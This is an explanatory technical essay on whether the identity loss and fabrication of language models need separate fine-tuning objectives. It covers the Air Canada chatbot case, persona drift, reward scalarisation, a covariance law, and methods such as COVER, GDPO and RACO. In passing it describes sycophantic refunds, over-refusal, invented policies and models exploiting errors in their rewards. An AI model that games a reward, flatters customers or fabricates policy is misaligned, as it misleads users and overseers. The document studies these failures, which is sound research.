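# Separate training signals for separate failures of language models, and the side effects of targeted fine-tuning

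## The question, and what counts as fixing one failure without causing another

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. Developers then adapt it to a job by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or judgements. Fine-tuning usually targets one behaviour, but it changes numerical weights that the model's other behaviours also depend on. It can therefore have side effects, which are changes, for better or worse, in behaviours outside the target. The general question is when developers can correct one fault without worsening another. The narrower question is whether loss of identity and fabrication of facts each need their own training objective.

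A support assistant for an online shop might have instructions that give it a name, a job (orders, deliveries and refunds) and a policy document to answer from, yet still fail in two ways. In some conversations it drops its role and presents itself as another company's general-purpose chatbot. In others it stays in role but tells customers they have 60 days to return an opened item, when the policy document allows 14.

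An invented refund policy can cost a company money. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. According to the airline's own policy page, they could not claim it after travelling. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's statements, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The decision did not depend on this, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

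The shop's assistant can produce four kinds of reply:

| | Facts right | Facts invented |
|---|---|---|
| **Role kept** | The shop's assistant gives the 14-day limit | The shop's assistant gives a 60-day limit |
| **Role lost** | "Another company's chatbot" gives the 14-day limit | "Another company's chatbot" gives a 60-day limit |

Suppose a grader gives each conversation one point for staying in role and one for not inventing facts, so either failure loses one point. Over 1,000 conversations, a version that loses its role in 200 and invents facts in 50 gets 1,750 points out of 2,000, and so does a version with those numbers swapped. Fine-tuning that turned the first version into the second would leave the total unchanged, even though the model would lose its role less often, which is embarrassing, and invent facts more often, which is a legal risk.

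Some evaluations of support agents use a single score. The release test in *GAUGE* (2026) gives a single score from 1 to 7 that covers policy adherence, task resolution, efficiency and professionalism. A second judge rates customer satisfaction from the visible conversation alone, so it cannot detect a skipped identity check. *DRIP-R* (2026), a retail benchmark, scores policy adherence, dialogue quality and task resolution separately.

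A deployed customer-support agent shows how much this matters. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training the agent and reports two main scores: the share of text answers that a judge model flagged for unsupported claims or rule violations, and the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need. With training to imitate example answers, 13.6% of answers were flagged and 80.4% of outcomes addressed the need. With training on a reward, the figures were 8.6% and 71.5%. Averaging the unflagged share with the need-met share favors imitation, 83.4 to 81.5. But experts who reviewed live conversations found critical errors in 3.1% of those from the imitation-trained agent and 0.9% of those from the reward-trained one. Neither score covers the agent's role, so the case is evidence about the tradeoff between fabrication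 and helpfulness, but not about identity.

Support assistants have other failure modes, which are kinds of bad behaviour that a grader can recognise and score separately. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user instead of being truthful, as when the assistant grants a refund because the customer insists. Harmful compliance is helping with a request that the assistant should refuse, such as disclosing another customer's address. Over-refusal is the opposite error of declining a harmless request, such as a question about returning kitchen knives.

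### How fine-tuning works

A training signal is any feedback during training that marks an output as good or bad. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, and it may combine several signals.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the signal is an example answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. For the shop, the examples might be transcripts of good human operators. Even if the transcripts are correct, an agent that imitates them may learn to state things it cannot check. Stoianov and colleagues found that about a quarter of the factual claims in the operator replies they checked lacked full support in the records their agent could reach.

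Preference optimisation starts from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The older method trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to score well on it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

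In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, a judge model with a rubric, or an automatic check. Stoianov and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others in the group.

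Rewards have errors, and a model under training tends to end up exploiting them. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost on moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, often the SFT version. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model under training, π₀ is the reference and β sets the strength of the brake. The average runs over the training prompts, and the penalty has no term for any particular behaviour. A model can stay close to its reference overall and still move a good deal on refund questions.

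Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains only a small adapter, made of two thin matrices whose product is added to a larger weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs much like full fine-tuning in most post-training settings. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways. A small adapter does not guarantee a narrow effect, because every answer passes through the layers it modifies.

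### Three things called identity loss

Researchers use "identity" for at least three properties of a model, and a fix for one may do nothing for the others.

**Misidentification** is a false statement about which model is speaking or who made it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked 27 models questions such as "Who are you?" and found confusion in about 26% of them. The confused models' outputs differed enough from those of other models that the researchers ruled out copying and attributed the confusion to hallucination. The form of the question also matters. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave their correct model family in 314 of 320 trials. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, instead hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures, with up to three follow-ups. Their judge model sorted the responses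 into correct answers, false first-person claims, hedged or indirect false claims, and evasions. The rate of false first-person claims ranged from 0% to 82% across 16 models. The two studies tested different models, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the question's form, but asking an assistant only "Who are you?" is the easier test.

A model that misidentifies itself also makes a false statement of fact. If a grader counts "I was made by another company" as both identity loss and fabrication, the two scores will move together because of the scoring rule. An experiment on how the two failures relate has to count such statements as one or the other.

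**Role abandonment** is leaving a character, either one that the instructions assign or the default assistant that training produced. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned fictional characters to seven models and had a judge model rate each reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, style, and staying in character. On the last scale, a reply that mentions being a language model counts as a failure. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the default assistant, so they counted the same admission as a success and counted replies written as a human, an invented software entity or a mystic as failures. Both rules apply to a support assistant that should answer to the shop's chosen name but not claim to be a person, so its developers have to write down which departures count as failures.

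Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, offer a stricter test for simulated people. Over 50 turns of linked questions they scored contradictions within the conversation, conflicts with facts found on the web, and changed answers when they repeated the opening questions. None of eight groups of persona agents matched 63 human participants on the three scores combined. A well-kept character and a factually sound one are different achievements on this test. (The "persona collapse" that Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, describe is another matter: many simulated people giving answers too much alike. One support assistant cannot have it.)

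**Persona drift** is a change in the character a model displays, either over a conversation or gradually through training. The measurements here concern conversations. *SPASM* (2026) repeats the same probe questions during a dialogue and measures how far each answer's text embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, is from that of the first answer. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied long coding sessions at chosen points, put a probe to each copy and then discarded the copy, so that probing didn't disturb the conversation. Because long inputs degrade models anyway, they also put each probe to the same model after meaningless filler of equal length, and took the difference between the two scores as the drift. On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after a real session than after filler.

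The evidence is mixed on whether "drift" is gradual, as the word suggests. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw characters fade towards the model's default over more than 100 rounds, but Ding and colleagues often found the full shift at the first point they measured. Lu and colleagues tracked the models' internal activations and found that their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Coding and writing requests kept models near the default assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. A shop that tests only with calm customers may therefore miss the problem.

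### Fabrication, missing knowledge and failed recall

Fabrication, which most papers call "hallucination", means stating invented or false content as fact. A model that never learned the returns policy and replies that it cannot find the rule has a gap in its knowledge, but it has not fabricated anything. Plain accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that the usual tests treat a confident wrong answer the same as a suitably uncertain one.

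Wrong answers also have different origins. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. The model may fail to produce a correct fact that was in its training data, it may have learned a fact wrongly or out of context, or it may over-generalise when a fact was absent from the data.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts that are absent from a model from facts it cannot reach, without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having encoded a fact if, given the original passage up to the missing piece, it could supply that piece in more than half of its gradable attempts. It counted as knowing the fact only if it passed the same threshold on each of four questions, two in each direction ("Which band first played at this club?" and "At which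 club did this band first play?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning such models failed to recall 25–33% of them. When allowed to reason first, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The right fix for a wrong answer depends on its cause. If the model never learned the fact, it needs new data or training to admit that it doesn't know. If the model learned the fact but has trouble recalling it, reinforcement learning can help without teaching it anything new. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes this as reinforcing the model's own rare correct answers. The method therefore requires the model to produce the right answer occasionally, and *Inside-Out* (2025) reports facts that models fully encode yet fail to produce in 1,000 attempts.

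For the shop's assistant, the policy is in a document, so memory matters less. But when Stoianov and colleagues replaced their trained agent's search results with the correct material in 207 conversations, the hallucination rate barely changed, going from 8.3% to 8.2%, because the agent still failed to stick to the evidence.

### How two failures can be related

Suppose the shop trains only for role-keeping. What happens to fabrication depends on how the two failures are related.

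If the two failures are independent, role training leaves fabrication unchanged, apart from measurement error and the general effects of fine-tuning. If they are opposed, fabrication rises, and it should rise further as role training continues. If they share a cause and the training affects that cause, both failures decrease.

The two failures could share a cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that a lengthening conversation gradually outweighs the model's initial instructions. The shop's instructions contain both the assistant's name and its refund policy, so an assistant that gives them less weight could get both wrong. If so, training that restored the instructions' influence would help with both failures. But teaching the model only to repeat its name would fix the role without stopping it from inventing policies, and the failures would then look independent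 even though they shared a cause. The result of a single training run is therefore weak evidence about causes.

Sharing internal components is a different relationship, in which improving one behaviour can make another worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found that some attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, carried signals for both hallucination and refusal. They also found that pushing the model towards truthfulness made it easier to persuade it to give harmful answers.

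An apparent conflict between two goals can come partly from the design of the reward, as it did for Stoianov and colleagues. When they rewarded only factual support, 24.8% of answers were flagged and 61.8% of outcomes met the customer's need. When they rewarded only coverage of what human operators had said, both figures rose, to 76.7% and 86.8%. Their final reward combined the two and added penalties for specific errors. It beat the support-only reward on both measures, with 8.6% of answers flagged and 71.5% of outcomes meeting the customer's need.

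### The standard for a targeted fix

A targeted fix must meet three conditions. The target behaviour must improve on conversations outside the training set. Other behaviours must stay within a set margin, and the developers must name both the behaviours and the margin in advance. A control run that applies the same fine-tuning to unrelated data must show that the change did not come from fine-tuning in general.

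The margin is a practical judgement. Stoianov and colleagues required fewer than 5% of reviewed conversation segments to contain a critical error, and measured 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3–1.6%. The right test is whether the whole interval lies below the limit, as it does here. "No significant difference" is a much weaker result, because small tests nearly always produce it. If an assistant fabricates in 10% of conversations both before and after role training, measured on two separate samples of 500, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −3.7 to +3.7 percentage points. That is too wide to rule out an increase of two points or more, which would take roughly 1,700 conversations per sample.

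The control run matters because harmless training data can also shift behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews work reporting that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless datasets such as school mathematics and reading questions. Harmful answers became more common in one model, became less common in another, and stayed about as common in the other two.

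If fabrication rises from 5% to 9% after role training, and from 5% to 8% after equally long control training on cooking questions, for example, we subtract the control's three-point rise and attribute only one point to the role training. Without the control, we would attribute all four points to it.

The control data should match the real training data in format and length as well as quantity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter, and that their judge model flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Content matters too, so it is safer to use two or three different control sets than one. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites evidence that harmless examples do more damage when they resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

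Developers also have to take the measurements from the model they intend to fix. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied how training changes models' responses to assigned personal attributes. In 40 of 42 transfers between models, a rescaled pattern from one model predicted the second model's behaviour less well than a single multiplier fitted on the second model.

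### Four meanings of "separate"

"Separate training signals" can refer to four different arrangements, with very different costs.

Separate scores are part of evaluation, where the shop keeps one count of lost roles and another of invented policies, however the model was trained. Separate rewards mean that each failure has its own signal during training, even if the trainer then adds or multiplies the signals into one number, which is called scalarisation. Separate data means one set of examples about the role and another about the refund policy, though both sets may be used in the same training run with the same objective. Separate parameters mean that different weights hold the two corrections, for instance one LoRA adapter for the role and another for the facts.

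The agent that Stoianov and colleagues built shows how these can differ. The core of its reward is p(0.3 + 0.7c), where p is the share of claims that the retrieved evidence supports and c reflects how much of the verified operator reply the answer covers. The two quantities are scored separately and enter the reward separately, but the result is a single number, computed on one set of conversations and used to train one adapter. Multiplying them also has an effect that two independent rewards would not have: an answer that covers the whole reference with only a fifth of its claims supported gets 0.2 from this core, less than the 0.3 for a fully supported answer that covers none of it.

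A claim that identity loss and fabrication need separate training signals therefore needs a qualifier. If an experiment shows that role-keeping and accuracy move independently, that justifies reporting two scores. Justifying two adapters would also require comparing them with a single adapter trained on the same data for the same number of steps.

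## The mathematics of training on several objectives at once

A developer can easily keep two scores for an assistant, but each training update moves the model's weights in a single direction, and that one move has to serve both scores. The usual solution is scalarisation, which combines the rewards into one number. If r₁ rewards keeping the role and r₂ rewards stating only real policies, the commonest version is the weighted sum

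s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

and training raises the average of s.

How good a trained model is depends on what other models were achievable. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no achievable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such models. Suppose one version of the shop's assistant keeps its role in 90% of conversations and gets the facts right in 80%, while a second version manages 85% and 70%. The first version dominates the second, so the shop can discard the second. If the second version got the facts right in 95% of conversations, neither would dominate, and the shop would have to decide which failure matters more.

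*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that a model that maximises a weighted sum of objectives is Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. If an objective has a weight of zero, a model can maximise the sum and still be worse on that objective than it needed to be. Real training rarely reaches the maximum, though. It takes many small steps and then stops, and performance on an objective can fall along the way.

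The gradient of an objective is the direction in weight space in which a small step raises it fastest. Two objectives have a gradient conflict when their gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. For example, a toy model with two weights might have a role gradient of (1, 0) and a facts gradient of (−0.5, 1). If the role objective counts for 0.8 and the facts objective for 0.2, the combined step is (0.7, 0.2), which raises the role score but lowers the facts score at a rate of 0.15 per unit of step size. The step (0.5, 1) would have raised both, so following a weighted sum of conflicting gradients can lower one objective unnecessarily.

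### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call it cross-objective interference when joint training improves some objectives and worsens others. Their main theoretical result predicts which objectives a small update will improve and which it will worsen, using only the model's current replies and their scores.

Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives reply y. An idealised update picks the new probabilities q that maximise

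average of s under q − (1/η) · KL(q ‖ p)

The KL term is the same kind of brake as the KL penalty in ordinary fine-tuning, except that it measures distance from the model as it was just before the update. The step size η controls how far the model may move. The solution multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with its score:

p⁺(y) = p(y) · exp(η s(y)) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If η is small, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs and Z is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the model's current average score. Dividing one by the other gives

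p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)]

So replies with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. To find the effect on a particular objective m, multiply both sides by its reward r_m(y) and add up over all replies. The change in the average of r_m comes out as

η · (average of r_m·s − average of r_m × average of s) = η · Cov(r_m, s)

plus an error that shrinks with η². Averaging over prompts completes the law: for a small enough step, an objective rises if its reward has positive covariance with the combined score, and falls if the covariance is negative.

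For a weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r₂, s) = w₁ · Cov(r₂, r₁) + w₂ · Var(r₂)

A reward's variance can't be negative, so putting weight on that reward never lowers its average. The average falls only if the two rewards are negatively correlated across the model's current replies and the other reward's weight is large enough for this effect to exceed that of the first reward's own variance.

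### A worked example

A customer asks the shop's assistant who it is and how long they have to return an opened kettle. The correct answer is 14 days. The model gives reply A half the time and reply B the other half. It could also give reply C, but currently doesn't.

| Reply | Identity | Facts | Score with weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: names the shop, gives 60 days | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
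| B: "a virtual assistant", gives 14 days | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| C: names the shop, gives 14 days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the developer cares most about identity and sets its weight at 0.75. With two equally likely replies, the covariance is a quarter of the product of the two differences. For facts, this is 0.25 × (0 − 1) × (0.75 − 0.625) = −0.031. The law predicts that a step of size 1 will lower expected accuracy by 0.031, from 0.50 to about 0.47, and the exact update gives the same figure. Expected identity rises from 0.75 to 0.77. After twenty such steps, the model gives reply A 92% of the time and expected accuracy has fallen to 0.08.

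With equal weights, B scores higher than A, the covariance for facts is +0.0625, and one step raises accuracy to 0.56. But identity now has a covariance of −0.031 and falls to 0.72. If identity has a weight of two-thirds, A and B tie and training changes neither score. No choice of weights improves both, because each reply scores higher than the other on one objective.

Reply C dominates both, and its combined score is the highest under any positive weights. But, as Lu and Jiang remark, the idealised step can only reweight replies that the model already gives. It multiplies existing probabilities, so if C starts at zero, its probability stays at zero.

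If the model instead gives C 2% of the time and A and B 49% each, with the weights back at 0.75 and 0.25, the covariance for facts is still negative. Accuracy falls from 0.51 to 0.39 over the first seven steps, but C is growing faster than A or B. Accuracy recovers to 0.65 by step 15 and reaches 0.86 by step 20. A developer who stopped at step seven would have concluded that role and facts were in conflict.

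A real language model gives every possible reply at least a tiny probability, so in practice the effect of training depends on whether C appears among the sampled replies. If C has a probability of 2%, a group of four samples contains at least one C about 8% of the time, and a group of sixteen about 28%. If its probability is one in a million, training would almost never sample it. (The idealised step ignores that real updates change weights shared by many replies, which could make C more likely even if it is never sampled.) When C is that rare, the easiest remedy may be to write some examples of it and fine-tune on them before any reinforcement learning. This changes the data and doesn't require a separate objective for each fault.

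### What happened when Lu and Jiang trained real models

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives. Five combine the rewards, including the plain weighted sum and a method that adjusts the weights during training. The other four compute a gradient for each objective and combine the gradients. The main test used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with three yes/no rewards. The accuracy reward required the right final answer, the clarity reward required a boxed answer and visible steps, and the brevity reward required a reply shorter than the average length of all replies so far in training.

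They counted interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another objective kept improving. They ran ten methods, including their own, described below, on three small models. Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, from Alibaba's 2024 family. On Qwen3-1.7B, from the next family, only the plain weighted sum showed interference. One method failed to learn, and the other eight improved all three objectives. The pattern was similar at larger sizes. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

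Because reinforcement learning is unstable even with one reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B was also trained on accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, down 0.059 from its peak. With all three rewards, it ended at 0.359, down 0.141 from its peak, so most of that drop came from training on the objectives together. This is still far above the untrained model's 0.020, so interference removed only part of the gain. In other tasks, training left performance below its starting level. On short programming problems, for example, the share of programs passing their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

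The brevity reward probably explains some of this. It favours replies shorter than a running average, so it keeps pushing length down however short the replies already are. Replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 989 tokens to 113, compared with 505 when only accuracy was rewarded, and outputs in a summarisation task shrank from 44 tokens to about four. A fixed length limit might have done less damage. A role reward is more like a fixed limit, because an assistant that has given the shop's name correctly gets no further reward.

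Tests of the law gave mixed results. In an instruction-following task, the "helpfulness" reward (a word count capped at 150 words) had negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of prompts, by far the most of the three rewards, and it ended slightly below its starting value. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. The objectives' gradients didn't predict these declines either. Across three models, the cosines between them were mostly zero or above, so there was little conflict of the usual kind.

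Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law being local, meaning that it describes one small step. That can't be the whole explanation, because many small steps that each raise accuracy should add up to a rise. If no two gradients conflict, a small step along their weighted sum also can't lower any of the objectives. Something outside the derivation must therefore be responsible. Real steps have a finite size and rely on a handful of sampled replies, they change weights that all prompts share, and the reported accuracy is on problems outside the training set. The experiments don't show which of these matters most.

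### Predicting a conflict before training

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested two easily computed predictors of whether two objectives will clash. One is how often the objectives prefer different answers in the training pairs. The other is the correlation between the two scores on the starting model's own replies, which is conceptually close to the covariance law.

The predictors mostly worked on human-labelled data. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and concision disagreed on 77% of pairs, and training improved one while worsening the other. The predictors failed on GPT-4-labelled data, where helpfulness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.81, yet truthfulness fell below the starting model's level at every weight.

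Much of that apparent conflict came from the scoring. The trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, up to about 970 words, and the reward model gave them lower scores. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition during generation, without retraining, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The law also uses the covariance among different replies to the same prompt, but they took only one reply per prompt, so their correlation partly reflects that some prompts are easier than others.

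A learned reward can also introduce interference. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one, and their neurons that promoted one quality often suppressed the other. Using a single judge model for both role and facts could therefore create a conflict in the reward before the assistant is trained.

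### COVER, a controller for the weights

Lu and Jiang turned the law into a training method, COVER, which adjusts the weights during training. For each objective, it tracks a running average of the covariance between that objective's reward and how strongly the update pushes each reply up or down. If the average is below a target, COVER multiplies the objective's weight by a factor that grows with the shortfall. Otherwise the weight stays the same, though its share of the total falls when other weights rise.

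On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best target cut the drop in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but it lowered brevity from 0.959 to 0.859. Accuracy's share of the total weight rose from a third to 74% by the end.

That target was so high that the covariance never reached it, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. It worked more like a schedule that gradually shifts priority to accuracy than like a feedback controller. Targets within the covariance's normal range made almost no difference. To test whether the timing of the weight changes mattered, Lu and Jiang fixed the weights at COVER's averages in the instruction-following task. Compared with these fixed weights, COVER did better at following instructions (0.714 against 0.676) but worse on the word-count reward (0.729 against 0.764), so the timing changed the balance between the two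 objectives without clearly improving overall performance.

COVER's results elsewhere were uneven. In the programming task, it cut the drop from 0.141 to 0.090 but again reduced brevity. It did not help the collapsing summaries, because most of the damage came before the weights had changed much. With GRPO, the method that Stoianov and colleagues used for their support agent, it only matched the plain weighted sum. On Qwen2.5-7B, only one of the four targets tried both reliably reduced the drop and stayed ahead of the weighted sum. COVER assumes that decline is gradual and that more weight will fix it. If the model never produces reply C, extra weight on facts only moves it from A towards B.

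### Why the same training harms one model and spares another

To explain the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Lu and Jiang looked at the whole training landscape instead of a single step. They asked when the combined score V satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

The left side is the steepness of the slope at the model's current position, and the right side is a constant μ times the gap between the current score and the best score, V*. If μ is positive, the slope can't flatten out until the model is close to the best score. If μ is tiny or negative, the condition doesn't rule out stalling at a mediocre point, such as one where the model does well on the easy objectives and badly on the hard one.

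The formula makes μ larger when the model already gives the best reply a high probability, when that reply has a high combined score, and when the gradients of its individual tokens reinforce each other. The probability enters as odds, so a model that gives the best reply, C, half the time has odds of 1, while one that gives it 2% of the time has odds of about 0.02. This part of the formula is therefore about fifty times larger for the first model.

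This is a plausible explanation of why newer or better-prepared models suffer less, but it is untested. Lu and Jiang didn't compute μ for Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 because calculating the terms takes too much compute for a modern language model, and a training method based on an approximation didn't give the gains they wanted. The condition also concerns only the combined score, which can rise while one of its components falls, even when μ meets the condition.

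### Normalising each reward separately

Another option besides changing the weights is to rescale the rewards before adding them. GRPO adds up each reply's rewards first, then subtracts the average for its group of sampled replies and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this loses information. With two replies and two yes/no rewards, if one reply earns both points and the other earns none, the rescaled values are +0.71 and −0.71. If the better reply earns only one point and the other still earns none, the values are the same, so the model learns no more from a fully correct reply than from a half-correct one.

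Their method, GDPO, rescales each reward within the group before adding them up. The reply with both points then gets +1.41 and the reply with one point gets +0.71. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch to keep them in a stable range. In a tool-calling task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

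Separate rescaling can give different updates to replies with the same weighted total, as *BalCapRL* (2026) shows for a related method. Training then no longer follows the weighted sum alone, which developers may not want. In the kettle example, B scores half a point lower than A on identity and a full point higher on facts, but rescaling makes the two gaps the same size. With weights of 0.6 on identity and 0.4 on facts, B has the higher weighted sum, 0.7 to 0.6, but GDPO scores A higher. GDPO treats the size of a gap within a group as an accident of the scoring scale. That is reasonable for comparing a yes/no format check with a score from −3 to 3, but wrong if losing half a point on identity really is a smaller fault than inventing a policy.

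The experiments also show how little weights can do when one objective is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens. Being brief is easier than being right, and halving the weight on brevity barely changed the share of overlong answers. What worked better was to pay for brevity only when the answer was correct:

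| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a competition mathematics test | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, brevity always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The same rule would help the shop. If identity earns credit only when the facts are right, A's combined score falls from 0.75 to zero, B keeps its 0.625, and one training step raises accuracy instead of lowering it. But the model then gets no identity signal on questions where it never gets the facts right. OpenAI's work on "confessions" goes further in separating signals by rewarding the honesty of a separate report that the model writes about its own answer.

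GDPO has not outperformed GRPO in every test. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, compared the two on programming with four sizes of model. Average scores were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. Their own method, which keeps the ordinary sum but divides it by a measure of how strongly the rewards correlate, beat GDPO by 1 to 2.6 points. They also noticed that, other things being equal, GRPO takes larger steps where the objectives disagree. When rewards move in opposite directions, their variations partly cancel, which shrinks the standard deviation that GRPO divides by and so makes the update larger.

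### Removing conflicts between gradients

When gradients conflict, a method can adjust them directly. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with preference pairs and no reward model. Its method, RACO, gives each objective its own DPO loss and gradient. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, then looks within a limited distance of that sum for a direction that helps the worst-performing objective more. In the toy model from earlier, with the distance limit set at 0.4 of the original step's length, the step (0.7, 0.2) becomes about (0.57, 0.46), which improves both objectives.

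Without a limit, this correction can overshoot and favour an objective that the developer considers minor, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the losses are smooth and the steps small enough, training approaches a Pareto-critical point, where no small step improves every objective at once. This is weaker than Pareto-optimality, since a better model may exist further away. The point is also a critical point of the same weighted sum of losses that plain training lowers, so the proof doesn't guarantee a better result than plain training gives.

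One test of RACO used Reddit summaries, with one objective for quality and another for brevity. The objectives conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, where the better summary was the longer one. With unequal weights, two rival methods mostly improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. These results measure how strongly the model preferred the winning text in held-out pairs, not the quality of the summaries it wrote. In a safety test that compared the models' own replies, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method.

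In safety training, conflicts between objectives seem to be real, and removing them seems to help. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026), a Mistral model scored 27.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after safety training confined to a risky group of attention heads. Removing the conflicting part of each gradient raised the score to 51.4%. Training a safer group of heads with the same correction gave 53.5%, so the choice of heads also mattered.

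Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, rank the objectives and remove from each lower-ranked gradient the part that overlaps with a higher-ranked one. They tested this method on a task from the Chinese retailer JD.com that involves picking out and explaining technical terms in product descriptions. Accuracy and completeness collapsed late in training under both GRPO and GDPO but stayed stable under their method. Their method also smooths the rewards and limits the updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

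All these methods assume that the harm appears as a conflict between computed gradients. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell with hardly any conflict, so the methods would have had little to correct there. All four gradient-based methods that Lu and Jiang tried suffered interference on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### The theory of safety and capability trade-offs

The results so far describe the training process. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead study the properties of a fully trained model. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a safe model on a new task and tries to keep it safe in one of two ways.

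One way is to mix in safety examples, so that training minimises the task loss plus λ times the safety loss. The original safety data is often unavailable, so the developer uses a substitute. The theorem bounds the remaining safety gap by a term that shrinks as 1/λ plus terms that grow with the difference between the substitute and the original. The loss of capability is at most

λ · Σ D(x) · KL(safety answer ‖ task answer)

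where the sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets, and D(x) is how common the prompt is in the safety data. If the datasets share no prompts, or agree on the right answer wherever they do, the bound is zero.

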